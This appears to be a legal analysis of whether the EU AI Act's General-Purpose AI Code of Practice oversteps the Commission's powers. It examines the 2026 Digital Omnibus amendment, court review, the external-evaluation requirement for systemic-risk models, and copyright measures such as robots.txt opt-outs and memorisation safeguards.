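Ebers states the rule in Article 291 correctly, but the same case law gives the Commission more room than his summary suggests. In a 2014 case, the European Parliament complained that the Commission had added to a regulation on the free movement of workers when it set rules for EURES, a network of employment services. The Court dismissed the complaint, holding that an implementing act may give further detail on a law if its provisions serve the law's essential aims, are necessary or appropriate for applying it, and do not supplement it.

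The legal distinction between spelling out a duty and adding one favours the Commission where a duty is vague. Nobody can apply Article 55(1)(b), for example, without deciding which risks to examine, how thoroughly, and when the remaining risk is low enough. Gasiola considered the duties so vague that a main benefit of the Code would be to clarify them.

A vague duty does not justify every requirement a code might impose. If a code required companies to publish every risk assessment in full, that would supplement the duty to assess and mitigate risks. Publication might well serve the duty's purpose by making models safer, which is one of the Act's aims. But it is not a way of carrying out the duty, because a company can assess and mitigate a risk thoroughly without publishing anything.

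The Act also contains a clue to which additions legislators wanted to control. Under Article 290 of the same treaty, legislators can authorise the Commission to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts, which Parliament and the member states can block. The AI Act gives the Commission this power over the computing threshold for systemic risk and the annexes that list what model documentation must contain, but not over the duties in Article 55.

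A code that lengthened the documentation lists would therefore bypass the procedure that the legislators created for lengthening them. For risk assessment, they provided neither a list nor a procedure for extending one, and left the detail to codes, standards and enforcement. So Ebers's reasoning is stronger against extra documentation, which he does not discuss, than against his leading example, the use of outside evaluators. His other examples concern copyright. All his examples come from the third draft, so even if this step of his argument succeeded completely, it would not show that the final text supplemented the Act.

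His conclusion also needs a qualification. One excessive measure would not necessarily have invalidated the approval of the whole Code, because the EU courts can annul part of an act if the rest can stand without it.

### Can a voluntary code impose anything?

The European Commission responds that "the Code does not impose obligations." Companies choose whether to sign, and signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the FAQ. The Commission's statement is correct for companies outside the Code. Failing to carry out a measure in the Code is not in itself a breach of the Act.

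The Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. These companies may therefore have to justify leaving out a measure even if the Act does not require it.

In 2024 the European Commission wrote that the AI Office could "enforce adherence" to the Code under Article 89(1). That provision lets the AI Office monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to approved codes, but a broken commitment is not by itself one of the Act's grounds for a fine. An official who finds that a signatory has dropped a measure still has to decide whether the signatory has also breached the Act. Dropping a measure that goes beyond the Act should not count as a breach, but if the code doesn't label such measures, officials will find it harder to tell which measures those are.

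*The AI Act's GPAI Code* argues that a code can record good practice and let companies volunteer for more than the law demands, so it need not either stop at the Act's explicit requirements or make stricter safeguards compulsory. The paper treats signing the code and accepting extra commitments as separate voluntary decisions. It argues that companies would have no reason to offer extra commitments if officials enforced them like legal duties.

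The paper suggests that the Commission could declare that extra commitments will never trigger enforcement, protect companies that try in good faith to keep them, or divide a code into core requirements and aspirations. These protections are close to what the model providers requested in the joint paper that Google filed in February 2025.

The proposal would remove much of the legal difficulty, since a company cannot easily call a commitment overreach if it is labelled optional and has no consequences. The Commission adopted only a temporary and much broader version of the good-faith idea. For the first year, it promised not to treat signatories as having broken the Code just because they had not yet implemented everything. That promise covered both core duties and extras, and it ended when enforcement began in August 2026. Labels also cannot settle what the Act requires. The paper concedes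 this and gives the example of outside evaluation, which somebody still has to classify as a core requirement or an extra.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many parts of the AI Act and replaced Article 56(6). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), six days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

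| Subject | Original Article 56(6) | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of codes | AI Office and Board | Commission and Board |
| Adequacy assessment | AI Office and Board together | Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Publication of the assessment | AI Office and Board | Commission |
| Approval by implementing act | Commission may approve a code and give it general validity | Deleted |

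Replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" changes little, because references to the AI Office already meant the Commission under the definition quoted in *Article 56*. But the Board, which used to make the assessment jointly with the AI Office, now gives an opinion that the Commission must take seriously but need not follow. Member states also lost the vote they would have had on an implementing act. These changes give more reason for Ebers's concern about weak oversight.

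Recital 41 of the amending regulation explains the deletion. Codes "have limited legal effect", it notes, and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so approval by implementing act is not strictly necessary. Providers should be able to rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. (The recital cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2) for this. The second reference is apparently a slip for Article 55(2), since Article 54 concerns the representatives of non-EU providers.)

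Ebers wanted the Commission to withhold general validity. Under the amendment, no code can receive it, so the Commission can no longer exceed its powers by granting it. The 2026 recital also contradicts his claim about the presumption of conformity. It cannot conclusively settle what a 2024 law meant, but Recital 117 had pointed to the same reading from the start.

The amendment does not affect his fourth step. Whether a measure supplements the Act depends on the measure and on Articles 53 and 55, and neither changed in this respect. The amendment did make the consequence less serious, because a measure that goes too far is now part of a document with limited legal effect rather than a binding act that the Commission had no power to adopt.

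The constitutional limit still matters for the fallback in paragraph 9, under which the Commission can set common rules through an implementing act. That paragraph remains in the amended text, which *Article 56 Codes of Practice* reproduces. If the Commission found a code inadequate and copied its measures into common rules, those measures would bind every provider, and Article 291 would apply in full. It is doubtful that the Commission could do this with the present Code, which it found adequate the day before the deadline in paragraph 9.

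### How a court could review the question

A company that thinks the Code goes too far cannot easily challenge it in court. The EU courts can annul acts of the Commission, but Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union excludes opinions. A challenger would have had to show that the Commission's adequacy opinion had binding legal effects despite its name, perhaps because it allows providers to rely on the Code. The challenger would also have had to sue within about two months, a period that ended in autumn 2025.

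FBF v ACPR (C-911/19, decided in 2021) shows an indirect way to challenge non-binding EU guidelines. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had issued guidelines on how banks should design and oversee their retail products, and the French supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it would follow them. The French banking federation, FBF, argued before a French court that the agency had exceeded its powers. The Court of Justice held that nobody could seek annulment of the guidelines directly, because they were not binding, but that a national court could still ask it whether they were valid. The Court then examined strictly whether the agency had stayed within the powers legislators had given it, because an agency that could issue any guidelines it liked would upset the division of powers in the EU. It found that the guidelines were within those powers.

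The judgment means that a voluntary text can exceed a body's authority, and that critics do not need to prove the Code is binding before a court can look at it. But a court might be willing to review only the Commission's assessment of the Code, because independent experts wrote the Code itself. The limits in Article 56 are also looser, and so harder to overstep, than those on the banking agency, whose powers the legislators had defined quite precisely. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to facilitate codes that cover "at least" certain duties.

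National courts will also hear few such cases, because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. One might arise under consumer law. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes in a footnote that the EU directive on unfair commercial practices can apply to a company that breaks a code of conduct it has agreed to be bound by. If a signatory advertised its adherence to the Code and then ignored a measure, it could be taken to a national court, which could refer questions about the Code to the Court of Justice.

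The most likely test is an appeal against a fine or an order under the Act. For example, a company that has not signed the Code might test its models thoroughly with its own staff, and the Commission might find that it breached Article 55 by not using outside evaluators. On appeal, the EU courts would have to decide what Article 55 requires, but they could do so without ruling on the Code's validity. If the article does not require outside evaluators, the Commission's decision would fail, but the measure would stay in the Code as a commitment by its signatories. A signatory that did the same would have to explain why it broke its commitment, but signing the Code could not add a duty to Article 55.

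## Contested measure: evaluation by outside experts

External evaluation was the measure critics named most often, and they could quote the Act to support their argument. An article, a recital and an annex cover the testing of models with systemic risk, but none of them requires outside testers.

### The wording of the Act

Article 55(1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to document their adversarial testing. These requirements concern how a provider tests, and Article 55 does not specify who the testers should be or whom they should work for.

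That question comes up in the recitals. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, the Act should require the necessary evaluations, "in particular" before a model's first release. These include adversarial testing, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

For models with systemic risk, Annex XI requires a detailed description, where applicable, of the measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing". A company that had tested only with its own staff could fully complete this item.

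If Article 55 always required outside testers, the words "internal or" in the recital would serve no purpose. This wording matters because Article 55 can be read in several ways, and recitals guide the choice between them.

### What the drafts required

Under the code's first draft, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes this commitment and points out that the Act did not provide for such audits.

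The requirement had become a separate commitment, II.11, by the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which divided it into one measure for the period before release and another for the period after.

Measure II.11.1 required independent assessors to carry out risk assessments, including model evaluations, before release for every systemic risk the signatory had identified. To count as independent, assessors could not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company could not control their conclusions. The rule would have applied from 2 November 2025, after a grace period that the drafters added because companies had told them there were too few qualified assessors.

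A signatory did not need outside assessors for a model that it had safely derived from another model, or for one at least as safe as a model already on the market. It could also go ahead without them if it searched properly, for instance through a public call lasting at least two weeks, and found nobody qualified. It then had to count the missing assessment as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. It could turn down assessors who refused to protect its trade secrets, even if that left it with none.

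Measure II.11.2 required signatories to run a research programme for outside researchers after a model's release. Signatories had to give these researchers free API access to the model on sale and to versions without some of its safeguards. They also had to promise not to retaliate against researchers who followed certain rules. A company that made its model fully open-source met this measure automatically.

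Measure II.4.11 set out what internal and external evaluation teams needed, including qualifications, computing power, engineering support and enough time. The guideline for most tests was 20 business days. Teams could be given access to the model's weights and inner workings if a test needed it, but signatories were to grant the lowest level of access that allowed rigorous testing.

The separate list of commitments in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* said more simply that signatories would obtain outside assessments before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Outside assessment was therefore the default. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the third draft because providers could exempt themselves less easily than under the second.

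### The objection

Microsoft's case for making outside assessment optional rested on Recital 114, which in its view "explicitly allows providers to choose". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* proposed that the Code should encourage outside assessment before release if three conditions were met:

- the model posed additional risks compared with existing models;
- the provider lacked the expertise to assess them itself;
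- the provider could find qualified assessors.

Ebers reached the same conclusion on Verfassungsblog. He read Article 55(1)(a) and Recital 114 as calling only for adversarial testing, not independent risk assessments. His summary leaves out that the recital does mention independent external testing, as one of two options. But he was right about a difference in scope. The third draft called for outsiders to carry out "systemic risk assessments", of which model evaluations were only a part, while the recital mentions outsiders only for testing. Testers can report that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, but assessing the risk also requires estimating how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do.

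CCIA claimed that legislators had "explicitly rejected" a mandate, and repeated the claim on its Disruptive Competition Project blog. If this is true, it strengthens this argument, because the Act's silence was not an oversight for the Code to correct.

### Did the legislators reject a mandate?

The negotiating position that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 included an Article 28b on foundation models, the term then in use for models of this kind. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks using appropriate methods, "such as with the involvement of independent experts". They would also have had to assess qualities such as safety and predictability by appropriate methods, for example "model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts". These duties would have applied to every foundation model, not just the most capable.

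The adopted Act has no such article. Article 55 does not mention independent experts, and Recital 114 presents external testing as an alternative to internal testing. The negotiators did remove outside experts from providers' binding duties. But Parliament had introduced them with the words "such as", as an example of a suitable method, so a provider could probably have complied with Article 28b without them. The legislators dropped a recommendation, which is less than CCIA claimed.

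CCIA could have found better support in press reports from October 2023, which described a compromise that the governments and Parliament were discussing. Under it, outside experts would regularly test the most capable models for weaknesses. The final Act kept the adversarial testing but did not require outsiders to do it. If the reports were accurate, negotiators considered something close to a mandate and did not adopt it. This doesn't show why they dropped it, and "explicitly rejected" suggests a clearer decision than the reports can establish.

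Article 92 of the final Act also supports the critics. It allows the Commission, in certain circumstances, to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or to appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. So the legislators provided for outside evaluators, but as a tool for the Commission in particular cases. It is hard to believe that they also meant Article 55 to require outside evaluators for every model without mentioning them.

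Soder and Oueslati (2025) unintentionally provide a similar argument in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. They wanted the Code to require outside assessment by default, and they pointed out that the EU already requires it for large online platforms, medical devices and machines. These examples give some support to the policy, but they weaken the legal case for putting it in the Code, because legislators wrote those requirements into law.

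### What "as appropriate" means

The best reply to the critics concedes that the Act contains no general mandate and relies instead on the words "as appropriate". In legislation the phrase normally sets a standard that others can check, though Microsoft treated it as leaving the choice to the provider. A builder required to use wood or steel beams as appropriate, for example, would not be free to use wood where it could not carry the load. Similarly, the Commission or a court could find that internal testing was inappropriate for a particular model.

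A small provider with no biologists on its staff might be unable to tell whether its model's advice on growing a virus would work. Testing a model's information about nuclear weapons may require people with access to classified material. A provider that lacked such experts and relied on its own staff alone would struggle to show that its evaluation reflected the state of the art. Article 55 would then oblige it to get help, which in practice would often mean using outsiders.

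A stronger version of the reply would hold that outside evaluators are almost always necessary. Soder and Oueslati argue that testers of general-purpose models have great freedom to choose their methods, and that a company testing its own model has a financial interest in the result. They compare this to writing and grading one's own exam. If they are right, even excellent in-house testers cannot match independent ones, because the problem is who employs them. But Recital 114 accepts that internal testing can be appropriate, so the legislators cannot have thought that independence was always essential.

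Defenders of the measure could also argue that outside testing has become part of the state of the art because leading companies already use it. But Article 55 applies that phrase to "protocols and tools", which most naturally means the methods of testing rather than the testers' employer. Outside testing was also still fairly limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes developers as taking part in outside evaluations voluntarily, with substantial power over the terms, and notes the small number of qualified assessors. If independent testing became routine and its protocols specified who could carry it out, the duty in Article 55 might expand without any amendment to the Act.

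The reply therefore supports requiring providers to use outside evaluators when their own testing would not be good enough, but not whenever outside evaluators are available.

### The final rule

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept outside evaluation as the default. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own tests. The rule applies to every full risk assessment, which signatories must carry out at least before release.

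| Subject | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' task before release | Risk assessments, including model evaluations | Model evaluations |
| Models exempt before release | Safely derived models; similarly safe or safer models | Similarly safe or safer models |
| Suggested length of a public call for evaluators | At least two weeks | 20 business days |
| If the search fails | Release possible, with the added uncertainty taken into account | The same |
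| Outsiders' access after release | The model on sale and versions without certain safeguards | The same in substance, plus the model's reasoning where available |
| Exemption after release | Fully open-source models count as complying | Similarly safe or safer models |

The change in the first row addresses part of Ebers's objection, because outsiders now do only the kind of work that Recital 114 mentions. The company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable.

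The exemption for similarly safe or safer models depends on a comparison with a "safe reference model". This can be a model that was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or one that has since gone through the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The signatory must know the reference model well, which is presumed if the signatory developed it, and must have no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

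The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference model:

- The signatory does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The signatory knows of no other difference, for instance in the model's tools or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

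Suppose Company A released a large model in spring 2025 and now wants to sell a cheaper version. The new version still counts as a model with systemic risk, but it scores lower than the original on every relevant benchmark, has the same safeguards and cannot use any new tools. If there are no other grounds for concern, Company A may skip external evaluation. It still has to test the model itself and explain in its report to the AI Office why the exemption applies. If the original later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped.

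Company B has a new model that is far better at finding software flaws than anything it has released before, and it has no comparable reference model. Its large, experienced team of security researchers does not exempt it from external evaluation for cyber offence. It has to look for outside evaluators early, for example by advertising for 20 business days. If no qualified evaluator comes forward, it can release the model, provided it finds the risk acceptable after allowing for the missing evaluation.

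The exemption applies to each risk separately. If Company B's model were no more capable in biology, chemistry and related fields than its predecessor and passed the other tests, the company would not need outside evaluators to assess the weapons risk in those fields.

Soder and Prović wrote that the Code requires external evaluations "under specific circumstances", whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* treats them as required if signatories can find qualified assessors. The second description is closer to the Code's text, which requires external evaluations by default and allows exceptions in special circumstances.

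### How much of the objection survives

The critics' central claim is correct. The Act contains no general duty to use outside evaluators, and from what is known of the negotiations, the legislators probably did not mean to include one. The third draft therefore went beyond Article 55 by requiring outside assessment of every identified risk, even though the draft allowed exemptions.

The final rule is easier to defend. The drafters had to turn "as appropriate" into something a company could follow, so they based the rule on whether a model is riskier than earlier ones and whether qualified evaluators are available. Both are sensible guides to when outside testing is appropriate. They are also very close to the first and third conditions Microsoft had proposed, although Microsoft wanted the Code only to encourage outside assessment in those cases.

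The drafters did not adopt Microsoft's second condition, that the provider lacks enough expertise of its own, so Company B's expertise does not exempt it from outside evaluation. Even if its researchers tested the model as thoroughly as any outsider could, with the same methods, and so did everything that Article 55(1)(a) requires, the company would still break its commitment under Appendix 3.5. For a provider in that position, the Code adds a duty that the Act does not impose.

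The drafters used such a condition elsewhere in the same chapter. Appendix 4.5, on checks of a company's cybersecurity, calls for independent external validation "if internal expertise is inadequate". Signatories may also replace many of the listed security measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective. Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent of either provision. Either one would have let a company try to show that its own testing was good enough, and would have removed most of the objection to evaluation before release.

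The exemptions also help the leading developers less than their number suggests, because they mostly apply to cheaper versions and modest updates. A company's new flagship model will usually be more capable than its predecessor in at least one of the risk areas, and then the default applies. The objection therefore still applies to the releases that matter most to Google, Microsoft and the other large providers, unless they cannot find evaluators.

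The industry argument is even stronger against the rule for the period after release. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for selecting evaluators, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Assessing a model's risks under Article 55(1)(b) naturally includes monitoring it after release, but Samwald and colleagues themselves list many other ways to do this, including user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws and watching public forums for signs of misuse. A company that used these methods well could meet its duty under the Act while refusing to let outsiders use a model without its safeguards.

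## Contested measures: copyright

Critics claimed that the AI Act does not require the code's copyright measures and that the measures demand more than EU copyright law does. Both claims are hard to test because Article 53(1)(c) requires only a policy to comply with EU copyright law, particularly with rights reservations.

### What a copyright policy has to contain

The reservations come from Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790), which covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns, trends and other information. Mining usually involves copying the material, and copying a protected work requires permission unless an exception applies. Article 4 provides an exception that commercial companies can use if they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved its use "in an appropriate manner",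 for example by machine-readable means if the work is online.

Lawyers disagreed about whether this exception covers the training of generative models, and the EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule. In its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google (C-250/25), a Hungarian operator of news sites sued over the use of its articles for Google's Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court on the case, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considers that the exception generally permits training, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). But he advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he also warned that some of his views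 on such hypothetical matters were provisional. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations.

Even if the directive's meaning were settled, it would not determine what a copyright policy must contain. The AI Act has an annex listing the contents of technical documentation, but none for the copyright policy. The narrowest reading requires only a document that explains how the provider intends to comply. Under the widest, any copyright infringement would also breach the AI Act, and the AI Office would have to decide copyright disputes. The wording fits a reading between these two, under which a policy "to comply" should contain steps that could realistically achieve compliance, and the provider should carry them out. Different companies could choose different steps.

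The words "in particular" make rights reservations the most prominent part of the policy but not the only part, so a policy may also have to deal with other copyright rules, such as those on copies that a model produces.

The drafters tried to keep the Code separate from copyright law. Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard were co-chair and vice-chair of the group responsible for the copyright chapter. In its final version, they state that following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law, which is for the courts to interpret. This partly answers the model providers' complaint of February 2025 that the AI Office would take over the courts' work. The individual measures changed as follows between March and July 2025.

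| Subject | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Follow it, including any later version | Follow it, including later versions shown to be workable |
| Other opt-out protocols | Best efforts to comply | Comply |
| Piracy sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude them | Exclude them |
| Datasets collected by others | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
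| Infringing outputs | Reasonable efforts to limit memorisation | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards |
| Infringing uses | Ban them in the terms of use, except for open-source models | The same, but open-source providers must warn users |
| Complaints | Accept them, with a right to refuse unfounded or excessive ones | Act on them diligently and within a reasonable time, with two exceptions |
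| Search engines | Encouragement to keep opted-out content easy to find | Encouragement to avoid direct harm to its indexing |

### Robots.txt and other opt-outs

The main dispute about opt-outs concerned protocols other than robots.txt. A robots.txt file belongs to a website, so it works well for a newspaper that runs its own site but badly for a musician whose songs are on someone else's platform. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, makes this point about music and film in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It wanted signatories to commit fully to every standardised machine-readable opt-out. It reports that the chair of the copyright group resisted this throughout the drafting, arguing that robots.txt was the only international standard available.

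The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have committed signatories only to make "best efforts" to respect other protocols. A protocol would have qualified only if it came from a cross-industry standard-setting process, or if it was state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed in EU-level talks that included AI providers. CCIA's objection that rightsholders could impose protocols without involving developers is hard to reconcile with this text. However, the draft did not give developers the veto that the eight Central and Eastern European associations requested.

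In July the drafters removed "best efforts", so signatories now have to comply with any protocol that qualifies. A protocol agreed in the EU talks now qualifies only if it is technically implementable. New versions of robots.txt qualify only if the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, demonstrates that both AI companies and rightsholders can use them.

The stricter commitment probably adds nothing to the Act. Under the directive, the mining exception does not apply if a reservation is valid, even if the company made its best efforts to find the reservation. A provider that ignored a widely adopted protocol for expressing reservations would therefore have trouble showing that its policy was to identify and comply with them.

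The law may require more than the Code does. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a suitable way to opt out, along with Google-Extended, Google's label for sites that want to refuse AI uses. In Szpunar's view, a sentence in a website's terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. The Code has no specific commitment on terms of use, though it preserves the right to opt out in any appropriate manner. If the Court agreed with Szpunar, a signatory could follow the Code's protocols fully and still infringe copyright.

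A related measure covers information about crawlers. The third draft required reasonable steps to help rightsholders find out which crawlers a company used and how it handled opt-outs, and gave publication as an example. Measure 1.3(4) of the final text requires publication, plus a way for rightsholders to receive updates automatically, although COMMUNIA's account of the final text treats it as having no public disclosure commitments. There is a good practical reason to publish crawlers' names, because instructions in robots.txt can apply to a crawler by name, and a site owner who doesn't know the name can exclude it only by excluding every crawler, including those of search engines. The automatic updates are convenient, but a company could respect every opt-out without offering them.

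In October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on another way for websites to opt out of AI training. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that they plan to support a common signal, which an Anthropic employee had proposed. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* explains that websites previously had to maintain separate rules for each provider's crawlers, and that the new signal in robots.txt will reach all participating companies at once. Cornelißen points out that it covers training but not the live retrieval of pages to answer a question. The signal was still a proposal at that point, so the Code's commitment on new versions of robots.txt did not yet cover it. But the agreement shows that developers could settle on a shared opt-out beyond the existing standard, which makes it harder to argue that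 such a process is unworkable.

### Paywalls and piracy sites

The measures on paywalls and piracy sites rest on the directive's condition of lawful access, though a provider could object that they have no basis in the Act because Article 53 mentions neither. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar reads that condition as ruling out the circumvention of technical protection and the use of obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (unauthorised online collections of books and papers). A company that bypassed paywalls or mined such sites could not rely on the exception, and a policy that allowed either would hardly be a policy to comply with copyright law.

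The drafters had already narrowed the commitment. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the second draft required providers to ensure they had lawful access to everything they mined. The third required only that they not circumvent technical measures, which is much easier to check.

The rule on piracy sites goes slightly too far in its final form. The third draft covered only sites with "no substantial legitimate uses". The final text covers any site that a court or public authority in the European Economic Area recognises as persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright on a commercial scale. If such a site also carries short films uploaded by their makers with no reservation of rights, a company could lawfully mine those films, but a signatory has to exclude the whole site from its crawling. In return, the signatory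 gets an official list and does not have to judge each site.

### Datasets collected by others

Many developers also train on material gathered by others, and the drafts' requirements for such material became steadily weaker. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the second draft would have had signatories carry out copyright checks before contracting for a dataset and seek assurances from suppliers of private datasets. Google had called the checks unclear in a two-page paper and proposed a duty of "reasonable efforts".

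Measure I.2.4 of the third draft was even milder. Signatories would have committed to making reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers used to collect a dataset had obeyed robots.txt, for instance by reading the supplier's website or asking the supplier. They would not have had to verify the answer or check individual works. COMMUNIA reports that the chair considered dropping the measure because stakeholders of every kind had criticised it. The final text does not include it.

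The overreach argument is weak when applied to copyright checks on third-party datasets, because the Act gives a good basis for them. Article 53(1)(c) covers more than web crawling. A developer that downloads a dataset and trains on it makes its own copies, which need permission or an exception just as the supplier's did. The Act also puts no copyright duty on organisations that only collect data, such as Common Crawl, so the developer's policy is the obvious place to deal with the problem.

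Removing Measure I.2.4 left a gap, because the Code's commitments on paywalls, piracy and opt-outs apply only if a signatory crawls the web or has others do so on its behalf. A company that trained only on ready-made datasets could therefore sign the chapter and have to do almost nothing about where its data came from. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025), published while the measure was still in the text, had already criticised the third draft for concentrating on crawled material. The final version states that copyright law still applies to data crawled by third parties, but it gives signatories no steps to take.

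### Infringing outputs

The drafters found it hardest to settle what providers should do about models that reproduce protected works, and changed their approach in every version:

- The first draft called for measures against infringement further down the supply chain, including in the systems built on a model. COMMUNIA reports that developers and civil society both criticised this heavily.
- The second required best efforts to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, large providers replied that the term was vague and that some overfitting was necessary for good performance.
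- The third required reasonable efforts to limit memorisation, to the extent that it led a model to infringe copyright repeatedly.
- The final text requires technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce training content "in an infringing manner". COMMUNIA reports that the chair had doubts about "memorisation" because it was a technical term with no legal definition.

The eight associations argued that the memorisation measure had no basis in either the AI Act or the copyright directive. A German court ruling has since given strong reason to doubt this. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour on 11 November 2025. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court found separate acts of copying when the model memorised the lyrics and when it delivered them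 to a user. The court accepted that the mining exception covered copies made while preparing the training data, but not the training itself. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court excluded training because memorised lyrics serve no continuing analytical purpose and are simply a copy that stays in the model.

On this view, copyright law is stricter than either version of the measure. A company could satisfy the Code by installing a filter that stopped its chatbot from reciting the lyrics, even though the model still contained an unlawful copy. The judgment is not final. OpenAI planned to appeal, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Szpunar's view that the mining exception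 generally covers training might help OpenAI there, but a general permission to train need not include keeping lyrics that the model can recite.

The industry had a better argument than the one about memorisation. Article 53(1)(c) is about the provider's own compliance, and when a provider sells a model to other companies, the model produces its outputs in their products. If only those companies or their users infringe copyright, the provider can comply fully without any safeguards against infringing outputs. The Code nevertheless requires these safeguards whether a signatory builds the model into its own product or supplies it to others.

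The courts have not settled this point. The Munich case involved a company that ran both the model and the chatbot. Szpunar's opinion also concerns a company's own chatbot, and articles that it retrieved live rather than learned in training. He considers that an answer based on such articles may infringe a publisher's rights if it recognisably reuses an article's wording, to the point that readers no longer need the original. He would hold the chatbot's operator responsible if this use is inherent in its business model or if the operator has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. The second condition resembles the Code's call for appropriate safeguards, but he applies it to the operator of a system. For a company that only supplies models, the measure has a clear basis if memorised text counts as a copy inside the model, and a doubtful one otherwise.

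COMMUNIA was instead concerned that a rule against outputs that merely resemble protected works would in practice require filters, which cannot easily distinguish an infringing copy from a lawful quotation or parody. It therefore welcomed the third draft's switch to memorisation. The final wording again allows for filters, although it limits the safeguards to infringing reproductions.

Signatories must also prohibit users from infringing copyright with their models. No rule of EU copyright law requires a company to put this prohibition in its terms, so a provider with good technical safeguards could comply with the law and still break the commitment. This is an added duty, but a provider can meet it by adding one sentence to its terms. Providers of open-source models do not have to impose a ban, which could conflict with their licences. They need only mention in the documentation that infringing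 uses are prohibited.

### Complaints and search engines

In July 2025, CCIA said that the copyright chapter had worsened and described three measures as new: complaint handling, requirements for search engines and the process for developing opt-outs. All three were already in the third draft, published in March. Measure I.2.6 required a contact point and a way for rightsholders to complain, and Measure I.2.3 dealt with search engines and provided for the talks on opt-outs. CCIA may have meant that the measures were new compared with the Act, but that would not explain why the chapter had worsened since March.

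CCIA could have pointed to real changes in the same measures. The third draft let signatories refuse to act on manifestly unfounded or excessive complaints but set no standard for handling the rest. The final text requires signatories to handle complaints diligently, without arbitrariness and within a reasonable time. They can ignore a complaint only if it is manifestly unfounded or they have already answered an identical one from the same rightsholder.

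CCIA was also right that the Act does not require complaint handling, which is the clearest example of an added duty among the Code's copyright measures. Complaints can help a company discover that its crawlers are missing opt-outs, so the measure serves the purpose of Article 53(1)(c). But a company with reliable crawlers and regular internal checks could fulfil its duty under that article without a complaints procedure. Legislators expressly required such a procedure in Article 17 of the same copyright directive, which obliges large user-upload platforms to provide one for users whose material they block. Complaints under the Code also concern breaches of the Code's own commitments, so the mechanism partly serves to enforce the Code itself.

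CCIA wrongly describes the search-engine rule as a requirement. The rule was closer to one in the first draft. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024) reports that, under that draft, providers would have ensured that excluding a crawler did not make content harder to find. The third draft and the final text only encourage companies with search engines to take appropriate measures, so a signatory that takes none breaks no commitment. The final text is also narrower than the third draft, covering only direct effects on indexing.

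The encouragement addresses a real problem, because a publisher could not realistically use its right to opt out of training if doing so meant losing its search traffic. But Article 53 does not regulate how search engines rank or index websites, so it would have been difficult to base a binding rule on it.

### The rightsholders' opposite complaint

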